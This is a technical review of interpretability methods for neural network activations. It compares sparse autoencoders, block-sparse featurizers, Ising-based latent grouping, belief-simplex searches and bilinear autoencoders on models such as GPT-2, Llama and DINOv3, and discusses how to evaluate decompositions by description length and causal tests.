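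A block's dimension may also exceed that of the concept it represents. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with ten-dimensional blocks on artificial concepts of one to eight dimensions. Without the nuclear-norm penalty, the blocks that matched one-dimensional concepts had an average effective rank of 7.1. A strong penalty reduced this to 4.2, while the rank for eight-dimensional concepts hardly changed, from 8.1 to 7.9. Even with the penalty, blocks remain much too large for simple concepts, so the size of a block is weak evidence about the size of a concept. These are ranks of the weights, while those for DINOv3 are ranks of the codes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

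### Results on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. Every dictionary had 24,576 atoms, trained on 300 million tokens and used about 120 latents per token. For SASA, this meant 4,096 blocks of six atoms, with 20 blocks active. BatchTopK was the best SAE on first-letter absorption and on predicting which member of a family a token names:

| Measure | BatchTopK | SASA |
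|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full first-letter absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated explanation score | 87.7% | 83.2% |

The first row shows GPT-2's loss with the reconstructed activations, on a scale where the original activations score 100% and zeros score 0%. SASA falls 1.3 percentage points short of 100%, about four times BatchTopK's shortfall.

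Member prediction tests whether a classifier can tell which member of a family a text mentions, such as which weekday, from the parts that best detect that family. SASA could first use one block of six atoms, and each SAE up to six latents. With 24 atoms, SASA's accuracy rose to 94.8% and BatchTopK's to 86.7%. The gap was smaller than with six, which suggests that the SAE contains much of the same information but spreads it over more latents.

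Other parts of the comparison favour SASA more. The absorption score for families treats a whole block as one unit, so each SASA unit has six directions while an SAE latent has one. SASA was also trained with normalised activations and a gradual increase in the learning rate, and the SAEs were not, so blocks may not account for the entire difference. SASA's advantage on first letters also depends on sparsity. With 60 latents per token, its full absorption was higher than BatchTopK's, at 16.3% compared with 14.8%.

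For the explanation score, a language model tried to describe each part in words and predict from that description when the part would be active. Blocks may have scored lower because one description can fit poorly when a block represents many related things.

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the block size in a dictionary half as large, again with 120 latents per token:

| Atoms per block | Active blocks | Prediction quality preserved | Full first-letter absorption | Average family absorption |
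|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 5.9% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 9.7% | 25.5% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 10.4% | 5.1% |

Large blocks work better for families with several members, but reconstruction gets worse. Blocks of two do best on first letters, which may need fewer dimensions. No block size is best for every concept, but a user has to choose a single size for all of them. In tests on artificial data, SASA with eight-dimensional blocks explained 92% of the variance of one-dimensional concepts, compared with more than 99% for a TopK SAE with the same number of active latents. For 16-dimensional concepts, SASA explained 83% and the SAE 47%.

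Concepts rarely seem to be split across blocks. Among the 500 most active blocks in one GPT-2 dictionary, the closest directions in a typical pair of blocks had a cosine of 0.13, similar to what randomly placed subspaces of that size would give. Only 0.16% of pairs had a cosine above 0.5.

### Steering with months and weekdays

To test whether a model uses what a block represents, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 8 of Mistral-7B, with blocks of eight atoms. They picked the block whose norm best distinguished month names from other tokens, and picked a block for weekdays the same way. They gave the model prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and changed the activation at "Monday".

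Removing the part of the activation that lay in the weekday block's subspace reduced the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Doing the same with the month block reduced the probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no visible effect, and removing another block's subspace lowered the probability by at most two percentage points. Since about half the original probability remained, the model must also carry the information elsewhere. For example, earlier layers may already have copied it to later tokens.

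In a second test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a vector equal to the block's average contribution at month or weekday names. At twice its normal length, this vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. Control vectors of the same length never raised these probabilities above 7.2% and 11.3%, respectively.

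The blocks therefore contain directions that strongly affect the output. But adding one average vector steers along a single direction, and Dalili and Mahdavi don't test whether an SAE atom might work as well. They also measured the total probability of all months or all weekdays, rather than of a particular one. A test of the subspace itself would move the activation from March to June within the block and check whether the model's answer changes to June.

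### Blocks that merge concepts

One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons. PCA places these categories in different regions of the block, and the five passages that activate it most strongly all contain the name of a weekday. Another block covers sports, championships and awards, and one in Mistral-7B covers cities, countries and continents. Each block can be seen as one broad concept with internal structure or as several concepts grouped together.

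Block sparsity encourages such combinations. Two concepts that never occur at the same token can share a block without increasing the number of active blocks, which frees a block for something else. If they often occur together, sharing reduces the number of active blocks from two to one. For the same reason, an SAE can learn a single atom for "red triangle". Larger blocks have more room for combinations. For example, a flat ring of months takes up only two dimensions of a six-dimensional block, which leaves four for other concepts.

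Merging makes the norm less informative, because a large norm no longer shows which concept is present. Merging also complicates the claim that most visual concepts have several dimensions, since a block with three unrelated one-dimensional concepts can have a stable rank of three. The separability and mixture scores that Engels and colleagues used on groups of SAE atoms could help detect merged blocks, since a block whose codes separate into independent or mutually exclusive parts probably contains more than one concept.

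### What a flat block leaves out

A block identifies the subspace that contains a curve, but not the curve itself. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found a complete ring of months in calendar order within one block, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But they found it by averaging the codes for each month and plotting the averages, and nothing in SASA's objective or code specifies a ring.

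For the GPT-2 block, they drew the ring by fitting a linear map that moved the months towards evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear map from six coordinates can place about half of the twelve months anywhere, so some of the ring's regularity comes from the fit. They acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates within it, and that they often had to interpret blocks by hand.

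The same gap affects steering. In SDXL, Fel and colleagues found that the activations within a block followed a curved surface instead of filling the subspace. To stay close to it, they fitted a Kohonen map, a grid of points that bends to follow the data, and moved from one grid point to the next. Neighbouring points produced similar images of hats or cups of coffee, but the axes of the grid had no clear meaning.

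A curve can also span more dimensions than its block has. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six, so a dictionary with three-dimensional blocks would have to flatten it or divide it among several blocks. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would fit poorly if applied directly to language or video, and cite work on how representations depend on earlier parts of a sequence. SASA's results suggest that blocks can still be useful in language models, but SASA processes each token separately, so it doesn't address that concern.

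## Recovering curved structure from a trained dictionary

If you already have a trained SAE, you may be able to study a curved concept without training anything new. A good reconstruction preserves the curve, so the difficulty is finding which of the SAE's thousands of atoms belong to it. Block-sparse training avoids this step by learning the atoms in groups.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

In the terminology of Bhalla and colleagues, an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed set of atoms reconstructs every point on it. The set S may contain no more atoms than the manifold's span dimension, and it must satisfy

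‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the atoms Dᵢ in S, zᵢ(x) is the latent of atom i at x, and ε is the tolerated error. The latents then act as coordinates for the whole manifold.

In tiling, each atom covers only part of the manifold, so different atoms are active in different parts. Place cells in the brain work similarly, each firing when an animal is in a particular spot. The extreme case of tiling is shattering, in which hardly any two atoms are active at the same point. Dilution is a redundant mixture in which several atoms are active at every point, the sets of active atoms overlap from one point to the next, and no small set is enough for the whole manifold.

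For the 24-hour clock, twelve atoms at the even hours, used one at a time, would be shattering. Dilution would be 24 atoms, one per hour, each active within three hours of its own time, so that six are active at almost any moment. Four atoms along plus and minus x and y come close to capture, but the definition allows only two atoms for a circle. An SAE whose latents must be zero or positive can't meet that limit here, because it needs at least three atoms to reach every direction in a plane. In practice, the definition needs to allow a few extra atoms.

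### The subspace recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible in principle. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat space, and three conditions hold:

- Some k atoms of the dictionary span that space.
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.
- The dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms, is less than 1/(2k − 1).

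An ideal sparse decoder using this dictionary then captures the manifold, with an error proportional to λ. For a circle, the coherence must be below 1/3, so every pair of atoms must be more than 70.5° apart. For a curve that spans six dimensions, as the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku roughly does, the limit is 1/11, which requires angles above 84.8°.

The proof compares the decoder's code with the one that uses only the k correct atoms. Both reconstruct the point almost equally well, so their difference must map to nearly zero in activation space. When atoms are far enough apart, this forces the decoder's code to put very little weight on other atoms. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), which grows without limit as μ approaches the threshold 1/(2k − 1).

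A trained encoder can fail to recover structure that the theorem shows is recoverable. The ideal decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates all the coefficients after choosing each atom. An SAE encodes in a single pass and may fail to select the right atoms even if they are in the dictionary. Training may also produce a dictionary that violates the theorem's conditions. For example, if twelve atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 30° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

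The theorem is also limited to a point on one manifold by itself. When an activation combines several concepts, k in the classical result behind the theorem must count all the active atoms. With 64 active atoms, μ would have to be below 1/127, or about 0.008. But any set of 32,768 vectors in 4,096 dimensions has at least one pair with an absolute cosine of 0.0146 or more, so no dictionary of that size can meet the condition. A decoder might still succeed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

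### Tests on known manifolds

To see which regime SAEs end up in, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 manifolds in all, and placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active latents.

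To test whether the SAE captured a manifold in this sense, they selected the atoms that best explained its variance, one at a time, up to about its span dimension. They then set all other latents to zero and measured how much of the manifold's contribution the selected ones reproduced. The score peaked near four active latents. With fewer, the SAE shattered the manifolds, and with many more, it diluted them.

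The peak probably doesn't mean that the manifolds are fully captured. The eight shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so a sum of four has about 10.5 dimensions, too many for four latents to serve as coordinates. The statistical links between atoms of the same manifold were clearest at 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to that number. The test also has little crowding, since the 48 manifolds together span only 126 dimensions in a space of 128. Real networks presumably have to pack concepts much more tightly.

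### What SAEs do with curves in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the test on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the curves and surfaces they had found with prompt templates. They tested five types of SAE: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The variance explained rose as they allowed more atoms per manifold, and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the span dimension. The need for nonnegative latents explains some of the extra atoms, but not most of them. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

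Individual latents often responded to part of a curve. On Goodfire's temperature curve, for example, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end and another for extreme heat was active at the other. Such latents resemble neurons with tuning curves, which respond most strongly to one value of a stimulus and less to values farther away.

The result for the curve of 199 years was more complicated. Some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years. A latent for years ending in 7 doesn't cover a local region of the curve. Llama splits a year such as 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token, so this latent may simply reflect tokenization. The digit and the decade also vary independently, so the curve might fail the irreducibility test of Engels and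 colleagues. In that case, the SAE would have correctly separated two concepts rather than broken up one.

### Grouping atoms by direction

The simplest way to reassemble a concept is to group atoms that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues connect every pair of atoms whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster. For each cluster, they reconstruct the activations using only its atoms and look for shapes in the result. They also use spectral clustering, which tolerates a few stray connections.

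This relies on the SAE having many closely spaced atoms for the concept. If twelve atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with its neighbours, so the clustering links midnight to noon through the hours between them, even though those two atoms point in opposite directions. If the SAE had represented the circle with four evenly spaced atoms, every pair would be perpendicular or opposite, and no positive threshold would connect any of them.

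This method found the rings of weekdays and months, and Mistral 7B seems to use the weekday plane it identified. When Engels and colleagues changed the weekday within this plane at layer 8, the logit of the original answer (the score the model gives it as a possible next token) ended up 2.01 below that of the new answer. Making the change with a probe fitted directly to that layer's activations put it 2.58 below.

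### Grouping atoms by when they are active

Atoms that represent the same thing should have related patterns of activity, even if they point in different directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) recorded which of about 16,000 latents in a Gemma-2-2B SAE were active in the same 256-token block, across 50,000 documents. They measured association with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, and grouped the latents by spectral clustering. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

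Blocks of 256 tokens are useful for finding topics but too coarse to show the shape of a concept. For example, latents for cold and hot weather may both be active in every weather report but never on the same token. Studying a curve therefore requires counting activity token by token.

Even then, raw counts have two problems. Latents that are active almost everywhere co-occur with everything, and two latents may co-occur only because both are linked to a third. To remove these effects, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and assume that a pattern of activity s has probability

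p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents, given the state of all the others. For two latents with no fields and no other neighbours, being in the same state is e^(2J) times as likely as being in different states. A coupling of 0.5 makes it about 2.7 times as likely.

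The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a manifold:

| Regime | Atoms in the group | Active at any one point | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the span dimension | All | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or very few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping subsets | Mixed |

The correspondence is only approximate when an SAE's latents can't be negative. In the four-atom clock, for example, the midnight and noon atoms are never active together, and neither are the 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. atoms. Two of the six couplings are therefore negative, even though the description is as compact as such an SAE can make it.

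To fit the model, Bhalla and colleagues predict each latent's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero. They then look for communities of latents with strong couplings, positive or negative. For each community, they run PCA on the codes and check that a few components explain most of the variance, as they should for a low-dimensional manifold.

Negative couplings are hard to measure. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and 64 active at a time, an average latent is active on 0.2% of tokens. Two unrelated latents would both be active on about four tokens in a million, so it takes several million tokens to distinguish latents that exclude each other from unrelated ones. There are also about 537 million possible couplings. A coupling of zero implies independence only if every pattern of activity is possible, whereas TopK allows only patterns with exactly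 k active latents. BatchTopK, which Bhalla and colleagues used for their search, is less restrictive because the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

### Why similar directions were not enough

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how closely two atoms are related. They took the three most important latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and checked whether each measure separated the nine latents into the right groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly. Pointwise mutual information did less well, and the cosine between atoms and the correlation between the sizes of the latents both failed.

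This result is compatible with the success of Engels and colleagues with cosines, because they clustered whole dictionaries, in which intermediate atoms could link the distant parts of a circle. With only three atoms per manifold, those links are missing. The way the three latents were selected may also have made cosines less effective. If they came from the same one-at-a-time procedure as in the capture test, each was chosen to explain what the previous ones had left over, which favours atoms that point in different directions.

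Nine latents are too few to settle which measure is best in general. Li and colleagues found that groups of atoms based on co-occurrence matched the atoms' directions better than chance, by 954 standard deviations in one test and 74 in another. These figures rule out coincidence but don't measure how close the match is. Related atoms tend to point in similar directions at the scale of broad topics, but they needn't do so within a single manifold.

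Once you have a group, you can plot it in several ways. For weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues got the most faithful picture by projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's atoms. Plotting the latents themselves worked less well, presumably because a latent is zero outside its own part of the manifold. However, the projection also includes anything other concepts contribute to the same subspace.

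### What the Ising search found

On the artificial data, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, and decoding each block separately reproduced all eight types of shape. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues applied the search to a BatchTopK SAE with 64 active latents. The search recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities without labels.

The method also found a manifold that the researchers hadn't been looking for, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Its atoms respond to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, and position on the manifold reflects the degree of uncertainty. Discoveries like this would justify an unsupervised method, since few people would have thought to write a prompt template for epistemic uncertainty. The interpretation is still a hypothesis about the model, because the steering experiments didn't include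 this manifold. We also can't infer from a few good examples what proportion of communities correspond to real concepts.

### The search for belief simplices

A more specific search looks for one particular shape. Consider a process that switches between hidden states and emits tokens that depend on the current state, which is called a hidden Markov model. To predict the next token, an observer has to keep track of the probability of each state. With three states, these probabilities sum to 1, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Earlier work had found such shapes, called belief simplices, in small transformers trained on these processes. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in Gemma-2-9B, using a public SAE with 16,384 latents. The search has three stages:

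1. Divide the atoms into 512 or 768 clusters so that each cluster lies close to a low-dimensional subspace. Unlike grouping by cosine, this can put perpendicular atoms in the same cluster.
2. For every token, add up the contributions of a cluster's atoms. Fit the results with an autoencoder that describes each one as a mixture of a few corner points, and try two to seven corners.
3. Keep clusters where adding corners stops helping after three or more.

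Thirteen clusters looked promising, eleven with three corners and two with four. As a control, Levinson assigned atoms at random to clusters of the same sizes, and three of these clusters passed the same screening.

Tiling can imitate a simplex. If three latents each respond to a different kind of context, a triangle can fit their activations even though the model isn't representing any mixture. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle predicts the log-probabilities of 50 possible next tokens better than any single latent in the cluster does. Position predicted better in three of the thirteen clusters for activations near the corners, and in four for activations in the interior. Five clusters passed at least one of the two tests, and no null cluster passed either.

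This control is weaker than it looks because position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, while a latent is only one. Any cluster with two useful dimensions could therefore pass, whatever its shape. A comparison with the best pair of latents would be fairer. The contrast with the null clusters could also be due to chance. If five of sixteen clusters pass and the "null" label is unrelated to which ones do, all three null clusters will fail 29% of the time. The study's very small p-values come from comparing tokens within a cluster, so they don't rule this out.

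Levinson also steered the model towards each corner and had another model judge whether the continuation matched the corner's description. The null clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the real clusters scored in the same range. The best cluster, which seems to concern grammatical person, scored 0.42. In that cluster, the judge could hardly recognise the corner for second-person text even without steering, and the successful steering was between first and third person. In the interior of the triangle, position also predicted no better than a single latent. The evidence therefore fits a contrast between two values at least as well as a triangle.

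The method worked to some extent in a test where the correct answer was known. On a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once, the best setting recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. Levinson calls the Gemma findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text in which the hidden state is known.

### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

Another option is to train a new dictionary whose latents can describe curved surfaces directly. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace each linear score with a product of two:

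zᵢ = (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x).

Such a latent is a quadratic function of the activation. Adding several of them gives another quadratic function, which can be written as

z = xᵀWx = Σⱼ λⱼ (vⱼ · x)²,

where the vⱼ are perpendicular directions and the λⱼ are weights, all of which can be calculated from the trained matrix W without running any data. If W has two equal positive weights in the plane of the clock, then z is the squared distance from the centre. It has the same value at every hour, so a single latent identifies the whole circle. With other weights, the points where z has a given value form an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid. A ReLU latent can only have a flat boundary, however many atoms you add together to make it.

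The decoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates, instead of x. For an activation with 1,024 coordinates, the matrix has about a million entries, but the squared error can be calculated from the latents and weights without building it. Because x and −x produce the same matrix, the autoencoder couldn't distinguish 3 a.m. from 3 p.m. if the activation contained only the clock. Other active concepts can help, since the products then indicate the clock's sign relative to theirs.

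Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on Qwen3-0.6B and used the learned weights to combine latents that seemed to work together. They inspected about 50 combinations and found nonlinear structure in roughly half, including a circle for the first digits of years. A later version, described in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), learns the combinations during training. Each latent could use a shared set of 16,384 quadratic parts, but only 0.1% of all possible connections could be active, or about 16 per latent. Most latents needed five dimensions or fewer. Training took about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

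These combined latents reconstructed activations from Qwen 3.5 better than latents made from a single part. Dooms and colleagues take this as evidence that many concepts have several dimensions. But a latent that can combine parts can also use just one, so it should do at least as well on any data. They also report lower error than a TopK SAE in most layers, but that SAE could use only 32 latents per token, while any number of quadratic latents can contribute.

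The method doesn't always find a curve. In a sample of six latents that Dooms and colleagues did not select for their appearance, two were mainly linear and four consisted of clusters. A quadratic surface is also too simple to fit a curve that twists through many dimensions, such as a helix. For such a curve, the latent identifies the subspace, much as a block does, and you still have to plot the activations to see the shape. Nobody has yet shown that changing an activation along one of these surfaces changes the model's output as expected, and Dooms and colleagues leave that test to future work.

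### Whether tiling explains instability and weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain a common complaint about SAEs, that different training runs produce different atoms. If there are many equally good ways to tile a manifold, each run may find a different one. This fits their finding that SAEs with different atoms still agree on position along a given manifold. Bilinear autoencoders behave similarly. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, while the subspaces they covered together agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity.

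But a fine tiling should look stable even if it differs between runs, because every atom has a close match in the other run. This might be why Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours were more stable. Coarse tilings, and tilings of concepts with many dimensions, are more likely to look unstable. Tiling is probably only one of several causes of instability, since many of Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents respond to word fragments and punctuation, which aren't obviously parts of a continuous concept.

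The other complaint is that steering with a single atom often works poorly. On a curve, adding an atom moves the activation in a straight line and off the manifold. Suppose the clock is a circle of radius 1, the activation is at midnight, and you add three times the 6 a.m. atom. The activation's angle then corresponds to about 4:46 a.m., and it is 3.2 times as far from the centre as any point on the circle. To reach 6 a.m., you would also have to remove the midnight component.

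The geometry is correct, but Bhalla and colleagues don't test whether it accounts for the failures. Their steering experiments didn't compare against adding single atoms. Some evidence points to other causes. ReFT-r1, which beat the unsupervised methods in Shafran and colleagues' steering test, also uses one direction per concept, but learns it from labels. Choosing a better direction can therefore help without changing the assumed shape. A useful experiment would compare three interventions on the same concept: adding one atom, moving in a straight line within the group's subspace, and following the curve.

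Bhalla and colleagues call their own method of grouping atoms after training "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern of co-activation. Captured and shattered manifolds produce clear communities because their couplings mostly have the same sign, but diluted manifolds don't, and the team observed dilution in Llama. Goodfire, where they did this work, doesn't consider the approach the most efficient and is developing architectures designed to find manifolds. If you use it on an existing SAE, it makes sense to run the same search on random groups of atoms, matched for size and activation frequency, before interpreting a shape.

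## Comparing decompositions that assume different geometries

Reconstruction error can't show whether a sparse autoencoder, a block-sparse featurizer or a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) best suits the same activations, because it falls whenever a method gets more freedom. Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the image model DINOv3, with blocks of one to 32 dimensions. Reconstruction improved with the number of blocks in the dictionary, the number active at once and the dimension of each block. Larger blocks almost inevitably improve reconstruction, since a three-dimensional block can represent everything a two-dimensional one can. Choosing by reconstruction error would ultimately lead to a single block spanning all 768 dimensions, which would reproduce every activation but separate no concepts.

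The advantage of blocks over single atoms also shrank as the dictionaries grew, because a large dictionary can cover a concept with several small parts. So a ranking by error at one dictionary size may not hold at another.

### How accurate a reconstruction needs to be

Reconstruction is still useful as a minimum requirement. Fel and colleagues estimated the minimum for three tasks by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passing them to fixed linear probes. Classification and segmentation performance hardly dropped until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. A decomposition whose R² is below the minimum for a task has probably lost something the task needs.

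The floor depends on the task, so someone studying spatial concepts should use the stricter floor. It may also be too lenient, because rounding spreads the error thinly over all coordinates, whereas a decomposition can lose a rare concept completely. A concept that accounts for 1% of the variance could vanish while R² stayed at 0.95. Running the task on the reconstructions is therefore worthwhile. For a language model, the natural task is predicting the next token.

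### Description length

Among methods that clear the floor, one can prefer the one that describes activations in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea, the minimum description length principle, to SAEs. They imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the dictionary. If L₀ latents are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, the message needs at most about

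L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits.

Describing an activation with a GPT-2 SAE that has 65 of its 25,000 latents active takes 1,405 bits, at 7 bits per value. Sending the 768 coordinates directly would take 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible 128-token text. Only one latent would then be active, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006. The SAE has the shortest description with either total, though it loses 7% of the variance and the other two methods lose none.

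Description length can also penalise unnecessary splitting. Suppose two independent concepts are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one atom for each concept, or add a third atom for when both occur and use the first two only when one concept occurs alone. The third atom reduces the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But if each latent's on-off state is coded separately, the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If the concepts occur together often enough, the third atom shortens the description too.

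Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on SAEs for images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The atoms of the sparsest SAEs resembled whole digits, and those of the densest resembled small fragments of digits. An SAE of intermediate sparsity, whose atoms looked like pen strokes, gave the shortest description.

Fel and colleagues extended the calculation to blocks. For G blocks with k of them active, the length at a tolerated squared error δ has four parts:

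L_δ(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L_δ(z) + L_δ(r) + L(D)/N.

The first term, the support term, counts the bits needed to identify the active blocks, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G. The code term counts the bits for the coordinates within those blocks, and the residual term counts the bits for what the blocks leave unexplained. The last term is the number of bits needed to send the dictionary, divided by the number of activations, N. In the code and residual terms, a coordinate with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits if σ² is greater than δ, and no bits otherwise.

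The support term is where blocks have the clearest advantage. This table compares two dictionaries with the same number of atoms, using 7 bits for the size of each coefficient:

| | 24,576 atoms, 48 active | 8,192 blocks of three, 16 active |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active parts | 497 bits | 164 bits |
| Sizes of 48 coefficients | 336 bits | 336 bits |
| Signs of the coefficients | 0 bits | 48 bits |
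| Total before the residual | 833 bits | 548 bits |

The SAE can combine any 48 atoms, while the block method must use them in fixed groups of three. The block method will therefore leave a larger residual unless concepts occupy the subspaces these groups span. It still gives the shorter description overall if the extra residual takes fewer than 285 bits to encode.

In DINOv3, at the floor for classification, the Grassmannian version had its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. The best size for the vanilla version was between one and three. A block of one dimension is in effect an SAE, so the case for blocks is weaker there. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust only the general direction of the effect.

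Their graphs also don't show the saving in the table. In the graphs, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed as the blocks grow, so identifying the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every block size. A dictionary with blocks of three has three times as many atoms, and three times as many active coordinates, as the SAE beside it. Its description is shorter because its residual is smaller. It would be fairer to compare 8,192 blocks of two, with 16 active, against 16,384 atoms, with 32 active. Both settings are in the range they trained.

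### How much depends on the coding scheme

A decomposition's description length depends on the rule used to encode it in bits, and a different rule can change the ranking. The support term treats every combination of active parts as equally likely. If an SAE's atoms always fired in the same groups of three, a code that listed the groups could identify the active ones in 164 bits, the same number as for blocks. Real atoms don't fire so regularly, but any regularity would reduce the advantage of blocks. Ayonrinde and colleagues similarly point out that a hierarchical code, which sends "bird" only after "animal", always takes fewer bits than treating birds and other animals as two unrelated latents.

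The comparison also depends on the formula for the residual's bits. In practice, Fel and colleagues replaced ½ log₂(σ²/δ) with the smoother ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ). If the residual has half the tolerated variance in each of 768 directions, the first formula assigns it no bits and the second assigns it 225, close to the whole saving in the table.

Neither rule can score a method higher for finding a curve. If the 24-hour clock is a circle of radius 1 and the tolerated squared error is 0.01 per coordinate, coding the two coordinates separately takes 5.6 bits by the first formula. Coding the angle takes about 3.7 bits, because 13 evenly spaced points on the circle are enough. A formula based only on variances can't account for this shorter code, so it favours blocks over manifolds.

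The description length per activation also depends on the size of the dataset. For 8,192 blocks of three in DINOv3, the dictionary adds 2.5 bits per activation when spread over 100 million activations, but 187 bits when spread over one million. It makes sense to calculate the description length under at least two coding schemes and to rely only on differences that appear under all of them.

A description can be short but uninterpretable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each part separately and then combine the explanations of the parts. Single atoms and blocks can both meet this condition because their contributions are additive.

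### Data with known answers

Researchers can use synthetic data to check directly whether a method recovers the concepts that generated the activations. But the data must have some geometry, and methods that assume that geometry tend to do best. In tests on data chosen by each method's own designers, block-sparse featurizers did best on sums of low-dimensional shapes, SpaDE on separate clusters, and matching pursuit on hierarchies.

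A method's failure is more informative when the data fit its assumptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200 directions.

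In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common directions. In this distribution, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A method can therefore miss most of the directions and still reconstruct activations fairly well.

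Korznikov and colleagues also found that methods explaining similar amounts of variance can differ in how well they recover the true directions. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated concepts, TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89% of the variance. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

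One could generate a dataset that fits each assumed geometry and run all the methods on every dataset. Doing well on data that fit another method's assumption is stronger evidence for a method than doing well on data that fit its own.

### Causal tests and the choice of unit

The result of a causal test depends on what counts as one unit. Replacing ten latents changes at most ten dimensions, while replacing ten three-dimensional blocks can change thirty. Limiting the number of units therefore favors larger units, and limiting the number of dimensions favors smaller ones because they can be selected more precisely. Reporting success against both the number of units and the number of dimensions would show either advantage.

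The choice of unit can also change what we conclude about a single method. When Shafran and colleagues restricted their MFA to centroids, only its multiple-choice score dropped sharply.

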